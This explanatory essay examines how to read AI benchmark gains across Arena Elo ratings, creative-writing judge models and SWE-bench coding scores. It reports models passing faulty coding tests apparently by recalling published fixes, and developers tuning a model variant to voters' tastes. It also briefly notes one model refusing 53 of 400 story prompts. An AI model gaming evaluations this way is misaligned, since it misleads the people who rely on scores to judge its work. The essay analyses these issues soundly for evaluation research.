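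So a leaderboard with a very consistent judge can turn a slight preference into hundreds of points. The preference need not be for anything important, either. If the judge reliably likes slightly longer answers, a new model that writes at slightly greater length will get a large gain. (Judge models' particular biases, and the creative-writing ratings that depend on them, are a subject for the next section.)

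So 100 points on one leaderboard can't be equated with 100 points on another. The five models in Anthropic's release table span 231 points on AA-Briefcase, while Arena's top 15 text models span 34. Some of this difference may be real, because models can differ more on AA-Briefcase's harder tasks, but the ratings alone don't show how much. A gain is better judged against the gap between two familiar models on the same leaderboard. Fable 5.2's 116-point gain is about half the gap between the best and worst of those five models, so it is substantial for AA-Briefcase.

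### How Arena collects votes and corrects for style

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad". Visitors can then vote again, but according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes are the first in their session. By November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

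Arena removes some votes before it fits the ratings. Its changelog describes a filter for very common prompts, which discards around 10% of votes, and another for conversations in which the user tries to identify the model. A third removes users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Since July 2025 Arena has also given less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, so that a few popular pairs don't dominate the result.

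A vote that is equally likely to go either way has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the rivals' ratings are well known, a model's rating therefore has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points after n votes, and a 95% margin of about 680/√n. This fits Arena's published margins fairly well. The top model's margin was ± 10 from 4,273 votes, and the second model's was ± 5 from 20,779. In one small category, the leader's rating was 1564 ± 25 from 605 votes.

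Arena therefore reports a range of possible ranks for each model as well as its position. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals are entirely above this model's, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of this model's. Arena counts two models as tied if their ranges of ranks overlap. The two leading models in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, both had ranges from 1 to 3, so they were tied despite Carbon's 7-point lead.

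More votes don't help if voters favour long or attractively formatted answers regardless of content. To correct for this, Arena adds terms for style to the regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that feature influences votes. For length, z is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), rescaled so features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference count more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the model strengths (β) and the style effects (γ) together, so β describes how a model would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting.

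In 2024 LMSYS estimated how much the style of an answer affects users' votes, and found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 Elo points, enough to win 56% of the time between otherwise equal models. Correcting for style moved OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

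Style control may correct too much, a weakness that LMSYS acknowledges. It can only use the answers that models happened to give, and longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more. For example, an answer that works through a problem step by step is both longer and more likely to be right, and the regression may attribute some of that advantage to style. A trial that randomly varied the length of answers while keeping the content the same would measure the effect of length more reliably.

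An answer's tone can also bias votes. In a later analysis, Arena added terms for the number of emojis and for a judge model's rating of each answer's tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In votes from one-to-one chats, the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term for each.

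### Choosing the best of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* described another source of inflated ratings. Singh and colleagues examined two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models and found that some developers had tested many anonymous variants of a model at once, without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025.

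Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would overstate the winner's true rating by about two standard errors on average. Each score would be the same true rating plus a chance error, and the largest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one variant would score above its true rating by more than the usual 95% margin of error is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%.

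With 2,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 7.8 points and the expected bonus is about 16. A bonus of that size raises the win rate against an equal rival only from 50% to 52%, but on the November 2026 leaderboard it would have lifted the model in 15th place to 5th.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the 17-point difference is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-rated version.

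LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the bonus at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which roughly agrees with the 14 points from the calculation above. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much more, but its figures vary, from about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage to about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena seems right to object that the simulated bonus depends on how widely the variants differ in strength, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily.

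LMArena also pointed out that fresh votes remove the bias. If a model is chosen on its first 2,000 votes and then collects another 18,000, the early votes make up a tenth of the total, and the bonus falls from 16 points to about 1.6. But fresh votes remove only the luck, so if the variants differ, the winner is the one that Arena's voters like best, and its advantage will last. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. A reader who wants correct code or legal research benefits only if voters tend to prefer models that are better at those tasks.

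The paper's other main complaint was that developers whose models appear more often get more data, because they see more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, whereas the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

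To test whether such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. That is a gain of about 200 Elo points against a fixed opponent, but the training helped little on other tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can improve a lot on one kind of prompt without becoming much better in general. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to its own leaderboard. The judge model may well have exaggerated the Elo gain, but that wouldn't explain why the model improved so little on other tasks.

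LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025. The paper discloses that several of its authors, including Singh, work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena also complained that the paper gave open models a share of only 8.8%, against 40.9% in its own statistics. The figures differ largely because the paper's covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's estimate for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

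Arena has since changed several rules. In September 2025 it began labelling models that it had tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until they receive enough fresh votes. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated in April 2026), Arena also promises a public list of retired models, in response to the paper's finding that 205 models had disappeared from comparisons without notice. But Arena did not adopt the paper's two strongest proposals, to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants. Developers may still test as many variants as Arena has room for, see the results privately and withdraw a model. Arena still gives them conversation data from these tests.

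### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version that people could download was a different model. On April 8, LMArena's organisers said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

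Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. It dropped in rank when Arena later controlled for emojis and tone as well as length and formatting.

In autumn 2026, Arena rated the released Maverick 1327 ± 4 with style control. A few weeks earlier, it rated the model 1287 ± 4 without style control, which suggests that Maverick's answers are shorter or plainer than those of its rivals. The experimental version's rating of 1417 is 90 points above the style-controlled rating and 130 above the other, equivalent to win rates of 63% and 68%. These are only rough estimates of the difference between the two versions, because the rivals, prompts and fitting method have changed since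 April 2025.

Picking the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would add far too few points to explain a gap this large. Most of the gap probably came from tailoring the model to voters' tastes. Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, but a developer who downloaded Maverick because of its 1417 rating got a different, lower-rated model. Under Arena's current policy, if the released model differs from the one voters saw, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has tested the released version.

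### Questions to ask of an Elo gain

A reader should first convert the gain into a win rate and compare it with the margin of error. Many votes can make the result look more precise than it is if they all concern the same few items, such as the 91 tasks of AA-Briefcase.

Both ratings should come from the same leaderboard on the same date, with the same treatment of draws and style. The difference between a rating in last year's announcement and one in this year's reflects changes in the leaderboard as well as in the model. It also helps to know who the judges were and what they were asked to compare. If the judge was a model, comparing the gain with the gap between two familiar models on the same leaderboard gives a better sense of its size than the number of points.

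Finally, the reader should check whether the rated model is the one on sale, at the same effort setting, and whether the votes were cast before or after its release. If the gain shrinks a lot when the ratings control for style, longer or more heavily formatted answers may explain much of it. If the gain remains, the new model is probably better at whatever the judges rewarded, which may not be what the reader wants.

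## Do higher creative-writing scores mean better writing?

A creative-writing rating depends on who compares the stories. The best-known automated ranking, EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, uses a judge model, while Arena's creative-writing category uses visitors' votes. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released less than a year apart, Anthropic's mid-sized model gained 475 points on EQ-Bench and 60 on Arena.

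### How EQ-Bench produces a rating

Samuel Paech built EQ-Bench as a test of emotional intelligence and later added writing tests. A Japanese guide, *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, describes the current creative-writing test and quotes its documentation. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model answers each of 32 prompts three times, which gives 96 pieces.
2. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scores each piece on its own against a rubric.
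3. The rubric scores give the model a provisional rating, and so a place among the models already on the leaderboard.
4. The judge compares the model's pieces with those of its neighbours. It picks a winner on each of nine criteria and marks the margin with one to five plus signs.
5. Glicko, a rating system related to Elo, turns these results into a rating and gives bigger wins more weight. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the rating settles.
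6. A final rescaling fixes DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 points and the small model Ministral 3B at 200.

Six of the nine criteria concern character, originality, writing quality, coherence, following the prompt, and atmosphere. The other three concern avoiding clichés, showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor. The judge could no longer distinguish between the best models on the previous version, so Paech chose prompts that require things language models do badly, such as humour, romance, unusual narrators, and keeping track of where people are in a room. A gain therefore shows progress on difficult assignments, but may be weaker evidence that a model writes better wedding speeches.

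EQ-Bench controls for some of its judge's biases but not others. It cuts every piece to 4,000 characters so that longer answers have no advantage, and controls for the order in which the judge sees the two pieces it is comparing. The criteria on vocabulary and metaphor are meant to stop the judge from rewarding difficult words and confused poetic prose. According to the documentation, nothing corrects for a judge's preference for its own writing. EQ-Bench also doesn't control for the judge's taste in style and content, a possible liking for stock AI phrases, or harshness towards models that tend to write erotica.

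The cut to 4,000 characters leaves only about 700 English words, so the judge scores any longer story without its ending.

The 96 pieces also provide less evidence than 96 independent results would, because they include three answers to each of 32 prompts. In a comparison with one rival, 96 independent results would give a win rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the three answers to each prompt always won or lost together, the standard error would be nearly 9 points.

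Scores from other websites need care. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* ranks xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, with 1721.9, above a Qwen3 model with 87.5%. The first number is evidently a rating and the second a rubric score, so their order doesn't show which model writes better.

### The same models on three leaderboards

In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) collected scores for the same models from EQ-Bench, Arena and Lech Mazur's story benchmark. Mazur's benchmark asks for a short story that includes required elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. In the version they used, several judge models answered about 18 questions on each story, mostly about how well it used the elements, and scored it out of 10.

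| Model | EQ-Bench v3 | Arena creative writing | Mazur (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 950 | 1295 | 6.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1484 | 1423 | 8.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 944 | 1307 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1415 | 1448 | 8.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1516 | 1384 | 8.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1777 | 1450 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1769 | 1462 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1965 | 1467 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1991 | 1444 | – |
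| GPT-5.4 | 2019 | 1429 | – |

All three put GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick far below the others, so they are consistent on large differences, but they are much less consistent on the best models. Sonnet 4.5 gained 261 points over Sonnet 4 on EQ-Bench and 66 on Arena. Sonnet 4.6 gained 214 over Sonnet 4.5 on EQ-Bench but lost 6 on Arena, which is probably within the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro is level with Sonnet 4.6 on Arena but 576 points behind it on EQ-Bench.

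GPT-5.4 has the highest EQ-Bench rating in the table. On Arena it is behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and every Claude model except Sonnet 4, and only 6 points ahead of GPT-4o. Mazur's benchmark sides with EQ-Bench here. Mazur has since replaced the scores out of 10 with a ranking from side-by-side comparisons, again by judge models. In April 2026 GPT-5.4 led that ranking, ahead of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. (Claude Opus 4.7 came just behind GPT-5.4, but it had refused 53 of 400 prompts, and its rating covers only the stories it wrote.)

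Two rankings by judge models put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude, while human voters on Arena prefer Claude. The judge models may share a taste that people don't. The tasks also differ, because EQ-Bench and Mazur set demanding assignments, while Arena's visitors bring their own, which may be easier. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

Arena's creative-writing ratings also correlate strongly with general ability. Schapiro and colleagues found that these ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.77 for EQ-Bench and 0.47 for Mazur's older scores. A model can probably raise its Arena creative-writing rating by getting better at following instructions, with little change in its prose.

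### Why the gaps differ so much in size

As the previous section explained, a judge that chooses consistently spreads Elo scores further apart. On EQ-Bench, larger wins also count for more, and the two fixed models set the size of a point as well as the level of the scale. The usual conversion from points to win rates therefore can't be trusted.

One experiment shows how far off a creative-writing score can be. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to write better fiction, then scored both the original and the trained model on EQ-Bench with three different judges.

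| Judge | Gain in rating | Win rate against the original | Gain implied by that win rate | Change in rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 577 | 69.3% | 141 | +4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 105 | 59.2% | 65 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 524 | 65.4% | 111 | +6.9 |

The fourth column applies the standard Elo formula to the third. The model is the same in every row, yet its gain ranges from 105 to 577 points. The win rates are much closer together, and all three judges preferred the trained model. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred it even though the rubric scores it gave the model fell slightly.

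Another version of the trained model, which had learned the same criteria in a different order, was rated 638 points above the original but won only 51.4% of their direct comparisons. Its higher rating must have come mostly from the size of its wins or from its results against other models.

The researchers also hired three professional annotators to compare 500 pairs of answers from the trained model and the original, in random order. The annotators preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, so the improvement was real. GPT-5.2's direct win rate was very close to the human figure, but the 577 points, taken at face value, would imply that the trained model wins about 96% of the time.

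### How often judge models agree with readers

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models they trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. The standard error on a test this large is under one point, so the training clearly helped. In a separate online study, the trained models' rankings of newly generated stories also came closer to people's preferences.

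An agreement rate of 73% can be enough to rank models correctly, depending on the kind of errors the judge makes. Suppose readers prefer model A's story in 60% of pairs, and the judge is equally likely to be wrong whichever model's story readers prefer. The judge will then pick A's story in about 55% of pairs, which gives the right order but a smaller gap. If the judge's errors consistently favour one style, the order can be wrong too.

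Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, reports much worse agreement, with EQ-Bench's scoring matching expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". At that rate, the judge in the example would prefer B. Surge AI gives no sample size, and "as little as" suggests that the figure is the lowest of several results. If it came from 100 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from 33% to 53%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

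Surge AI describes the EQ-Bench grader as based on Claude 3.7, the model family that did best on LitBench. The difference between 73% and 43% must therefore come largely from the readers, the texts or the instructions to the judge. Reddit users and professional writers may want different things. The Japanese guide names Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, so the judge has probably changed, which would make old and new ratings harder to compare.

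In one of Surge AI's examples, the prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model used four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended the story years after college. The expert judges unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash, but the EQ-Bench grader favoured the overwritten one on seven of nine criteria, including following the prompt. The grader favoured Gemini's story on the two criteria against verbosity and poetic excess, but only by one and two plus signs, compared with three to five on the others. Surge AI chose the example, so it shows that a grader can fail in this way but not how often it happens.

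Surge AI's ranking, Hemingway-bench, is based on more than 5,000 blind comparisons by screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places. The company has a commercial interest in showing that automated judges fail, but blind comparisons by experts are among the best evidence available.

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found mixed results when it used EQ-Bench's judging instructions on marketing ideas and compared the resulting rankings of models with those of human raters. The rank correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the correlation was 0.63 when the task was to produce wild ideas but only 0.24 for ordinary ones.

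The strongest evidence for judge models comes from tasks with known answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had a fairly weak judge compare models' answers in pairs, without access to the correct ones. On four of five benchmarks, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy. Correcting for style and self-preference hardly changed the order. The method worked even on questions the judge couldn't reliably answer. However, fiction has no equivalent of a correct answer, which gives every judge the same thing to detect.

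Automated judging is also cheap enough to repeat. A full EQ-Bench evaluation costs about $10, so a developer can test many versions of a model on identical prompts, which a panel of professional writers couldn't do. A judge that is right about three quarters of the time is very useful for finding promising versions, provided that people check the version it ranks highest.

### What judge models reward

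Length is the easiest bias to control, since testers can cut the texts or match their lengths. Repetition is a subtler form of this bias. Remeli and Hardt found that when both answers in a pair were right, or both were wrong, judges tended to prefer one that repeated itself after giving its final answer. Their experiments showed that the repetition itself caused the preference. Superficial cues like this could matter more in fiction, where judges have no correct answer to weigh against them.

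Self-preference is harder to measure. *Play Favorites* (2025) defines it as scoring one's own outputs higher than other models' outputs that an independent judge rates equally good. Without that comparison, a strong model could seem biased when its answers are simply better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) show that a judge that got a question wrong is likely to favour wrong answers generally, which earlier tests could have counted as self-preference. They estimate that correcting for this could remove 89.6% of the measurement error.

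There is less evidence on self-preference in creative writing. *Judgemark*, an older EQ-Bench test of judges, measured how much each judge favoured its own stories and those of related models, but it used only 19 pieces per model, and its documentation advises against relying on these bias figures. The table of three leaderboards offers a rough check. If a Claude judge strongly favoured Claude models, they should do better on EQ-Bench than with human voters, but relative to GPT-5.4 they do worse. Self-preference may still add some points, but it doesn't explain that ranking.

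A judge model may also give high scores to stock phrases that its own model family overuses. EQ-Bench publishes a "slop" score for words and phrases that language models overuse, and another score for repetition. Both are separate from the main rating, so a model can rise on the leaderboard while its prose becomes more formulaic.

Motwani and colleagues saw something like this when, alongside their main method, they trained a model against a fixed rubric. Its score on the rubric rose steadily, but its win rate against the original model on a separate set of prompts stopped improving early. The trained model repeated phrases more and sometimes inserted fragments of other languages. GPT-5.2 still rated it 210 points above the original on EQ-Bench. They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, while overall story quality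 peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell.

Comparing single stories can't reveal a loss of variety. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on how to test for it, criticises existing benchmarks for assessing each output in isolation. If a model writes nearly the same good story every time, each version can win its comparison, but a person who asks for ten ideas will notice the repetition.

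Schapiro and colleagues asked each model 40 times for ten words as different from each other as possible. At the standard setting, GPT-5.4, which scored best on the test, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40. They also compared five base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words across the 40 lists from 296 to 97. Models with higher MMLU-Pro scores tended to do worse on one measure of variety in answers to everyday requests (a correlation of −0.59). This compares models from several companies, so it doesn't show that any particular upgrade reduces variety.

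### What expert readers prefer

Blind studies suggest that judgments of writing quality depend heavily on the reader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts, making 10,920 judgments in total. When the AI models worked only from prompts and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers preferred the quality of the AI writing and had no clear preference on how well the excerpts matched an author's style. The models did much better after they were trained on copyrighted books.

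The trained readers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained readers scored 0.41 for writing quality and the general readers 0.08. The general readers' average preference is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them would like. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a similar result for Arena. Among 115 voters, personal rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, although a different way of calculating the personal rankings gave 0.43.

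*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds the same split, with both studies of average readers favouring AI and both studies of literary experts favouring human writers. The studies also used different writers and models, so the type of reader may not explain the whole difference. Experts aren't neutral judges. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the 28 expert judges had also written the human texts. They never judged their own work and didn't know which texts were AI-generated, but they may have recognised a style that their training had taught them to value.

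Most of these studies compare AI writing with human writing rather than one release with the next. Still, they show that a new release could score higher with Arena's voters without impressing an editor, or higher with experts without most readers preferring it.

### Checks that would show a real gain

The easiest check is to repeat the comparison with judges from other companies and report win rates as well as ratings. If scores improve with only one judge, the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. Agreement between several judges is better evidence, though they could still share a bias.

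The prompts should also be new. EQ-Bench's 32 prompts are in a public code repository, so a developer could train on them. Motwani and colleagues addressed this by also testing on FictionBench, an independently written set of prompts, where their trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original.

Blind comparisons by expert readers are the most persuasive check. An 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% requires about 200 comparisons, each on a different prompt. A preference of 55% requires nearly 800. The two texts in each pair should be equal or close in length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 such pairs, scored by professional evaluators who first spent eight hours practising with the rubric. They rated creativity, style and emotional resonance separately, which helps show how a new model's writing has improved.

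To test for variety, the same readers could see ten answers from each model to the same prompt and say which set they prefer.

Longer works need a separate test. Surge AI describes stories in which a character sits in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. A judge who reads only 700 words may not reach the mistake. EQ-Bench has a benchmark for longform writing. A developer who advertises a model for novels should report results on long, complete pieces that judges have read to the end.

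## Why do coding scores rise so fast?

A program can check code by running it, so coding benchmarks avoid most of the disputes about taste that arise in judging creative writing. They also show some of the largest gains of any benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can repair and extend real software, the best reported score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A 57-point rise on 731 items is far too large to be due to chance. However, many of the grading tests are faulty, and some models have passed by finding the published answer.

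### How a SWE-bench item works

Open-source developers keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug describes it in an "issue". A developer then submits a fix, called a pull request, usually with new tests. The original SWE-bench (2023) turned pairs of issues and pull requests from 12 Python projects into benchmark items.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark tests a model. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It doesn't see the tests or the reference solution, which is the developer's own fix. The grading program then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passed before and is run again to check that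 the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

These tests are weak because developers wrote them to check one particular fix. The developers had no reason to allow for other solutions, or to test parts of the program that their own fix obviously handled.

For SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original SWE-bench items, with three engineers per item, and kept 500. Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder. According to Scale Labs, SWE-Bench Pro's reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files, and human experts added missing details to vague issues instead of discarding them. The full benchmark has 1,865 items, but published scores usually refer to the public set of 731, which covers Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

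### Two score histories

On Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Progress seemed to be slowing, but the score jumped again within a few months. The scores below come from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, and from a table compiled by R&D World (2026).

| Model | Verified | Pro (public set) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
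| GPT-5.5 | – | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

The 23.3% starting point on Pro is GPT-5's score in the original *SWE-Bench Pro* paper, which tested every model in the same harness. Developers reported the later scores themselves. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in OpenAI's coding harness than in a plain command-line one. Some of the 57-point rise may therefore come from better harnesses.

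### What OpenAI found in Verified

OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures on Verified were due to the models or to the items. It ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 items that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, they checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

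One item with overly strict tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is that Pylint's diagram generator ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue text, so a model can fix the diagrams correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

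One item, from the mathematics library SymPy, has tests that check more than the issue describes. The issue reports that a root-finding function misses the root zero in certain cases. The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two other problems, and the tests check all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the reported bug correctly but fail the tests for the other two problems.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

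### What OpenAI found in Pro

A few months later, OpenAI examined Pro as well in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter used the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public items as suspicious. The flagged items then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision, counting 200 items as broken (27.4% of the public items). In the other, five engineers judged each item and counted 249 as broken (34.1%).

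The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the result to July 8, 2026. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. OpenAI was hardly neutral, since its GPT-5.5 was more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best model on this benchmark. But Scale AI has since confirmed that the faults are widespread. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale repaired or removed 480 of the 731 items.

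OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds. Three of them lower scores and one raises them:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | The tests require a function name that the issue never gives (Pylint) | Lowers it |
| Description incomplete | A scanner must list an app as "Sample", but the task doesn't say to drop the ending ".app" | Lowers it |
| Description misleading | The task asks for one space and the test expects two | Lowers it |
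| Tests too weak | The tests of a data store check only how it handles errors, so a version that never stores anything passes | Raises it |

The example with the spaces comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, and the scanner and the data store come from Dan and colleagues.

Weak tests affect Verified too. Its grading program runs only the test files that the developer changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of each project's tests on the accepted solutions of three coding tools. Between 7.2% and 8.4% of these solutions failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

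Three of the faults lower scores, but only for a model with no prior exposure to the hidden requirement. A model that has memorised the original fix will name its function `get_annotation` and pass. A higher score on faulty items like these may therefore reflect more memorised answers.

### How high should an honest score go?

If some items are impossible to pass without inside knowledge, there is a limit to what a model can score by programming skill alone:

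ceiling = (all items − items that skill alone can't pass) / all items

For Verified, the ceiling is (500 − 82) / 500, or 83.6%. For Pro, subtracting the items with weak tests along with the rest would make the ceiling too low, because both good and bad solutions can pass a weak test. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all Pro items (about 30) according to the agents and 9.4% (about 69) according to the engineers.

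| | Verified | Pro, agents' count | Pro, engineers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Faulty items | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Main fault is weak tests | – | 30 | 69 |
| Ceiling if no faulty item is passable | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Ceiling if items with weak tests are passable | – | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Best score in the table of models | 95.5% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The engineers counted 49 more items than the agents, but both counts give nearly the same ceiling because most of the extra items have weak tests.

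Claude Mythos 5's score on Verified is 12 points above the ceiling. The model passed about 477 items, so even if it solved all 418 sound ones, it must also have passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty ones. On Pro, its score of 80.3% equals 587 items passed, which is 26 above the ceiling based on the agents' count and 36 above the ceiling based on the engineers'.

The calculation assumes that a model can never pass an item through skill alone if the item's tests are too strict or its description is incomplete or misleading. This is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI calls the faulty Verified items "extremely difficult or impossible", and a strong programmer who studies how a project names its functions will sometimes guess the right name.

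Scale's repairs give a rough idea of how often that happens. Dan and colleagues corrected the descriptions of 27 items. Before the correction, every system they tested had failed the same 18, so at least one system had passed each of the other nine. If only two thirds of the faulty items are impossible, the ceiling on Pro rises to about 84%, which no score in the table exceeds. The ceiling on Verified would be about 89%, still well below 95.5%. This is a small sample from a different benchmark, and some of the nine passes may have come from memory. Still, it suggests that the Verified scores need an explanation more than the Pro scores do.

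The calculation also assumes that every other item is sound. On Verified, OpenAI didn't audit the 362 items that o3 solved consistently. A model can pass these, though o3 may have remembered some of the fixes. Before these audits, Epoch AI estimated on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that only 5% to 10% of the items were bad, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The best score is slightly above even the highest of these ceilings.

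The most likely explanation for scores above the ceiling is that the models' training data included some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software being tested, added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also probed several companies' models and found that all of them could reproduce details of some items.

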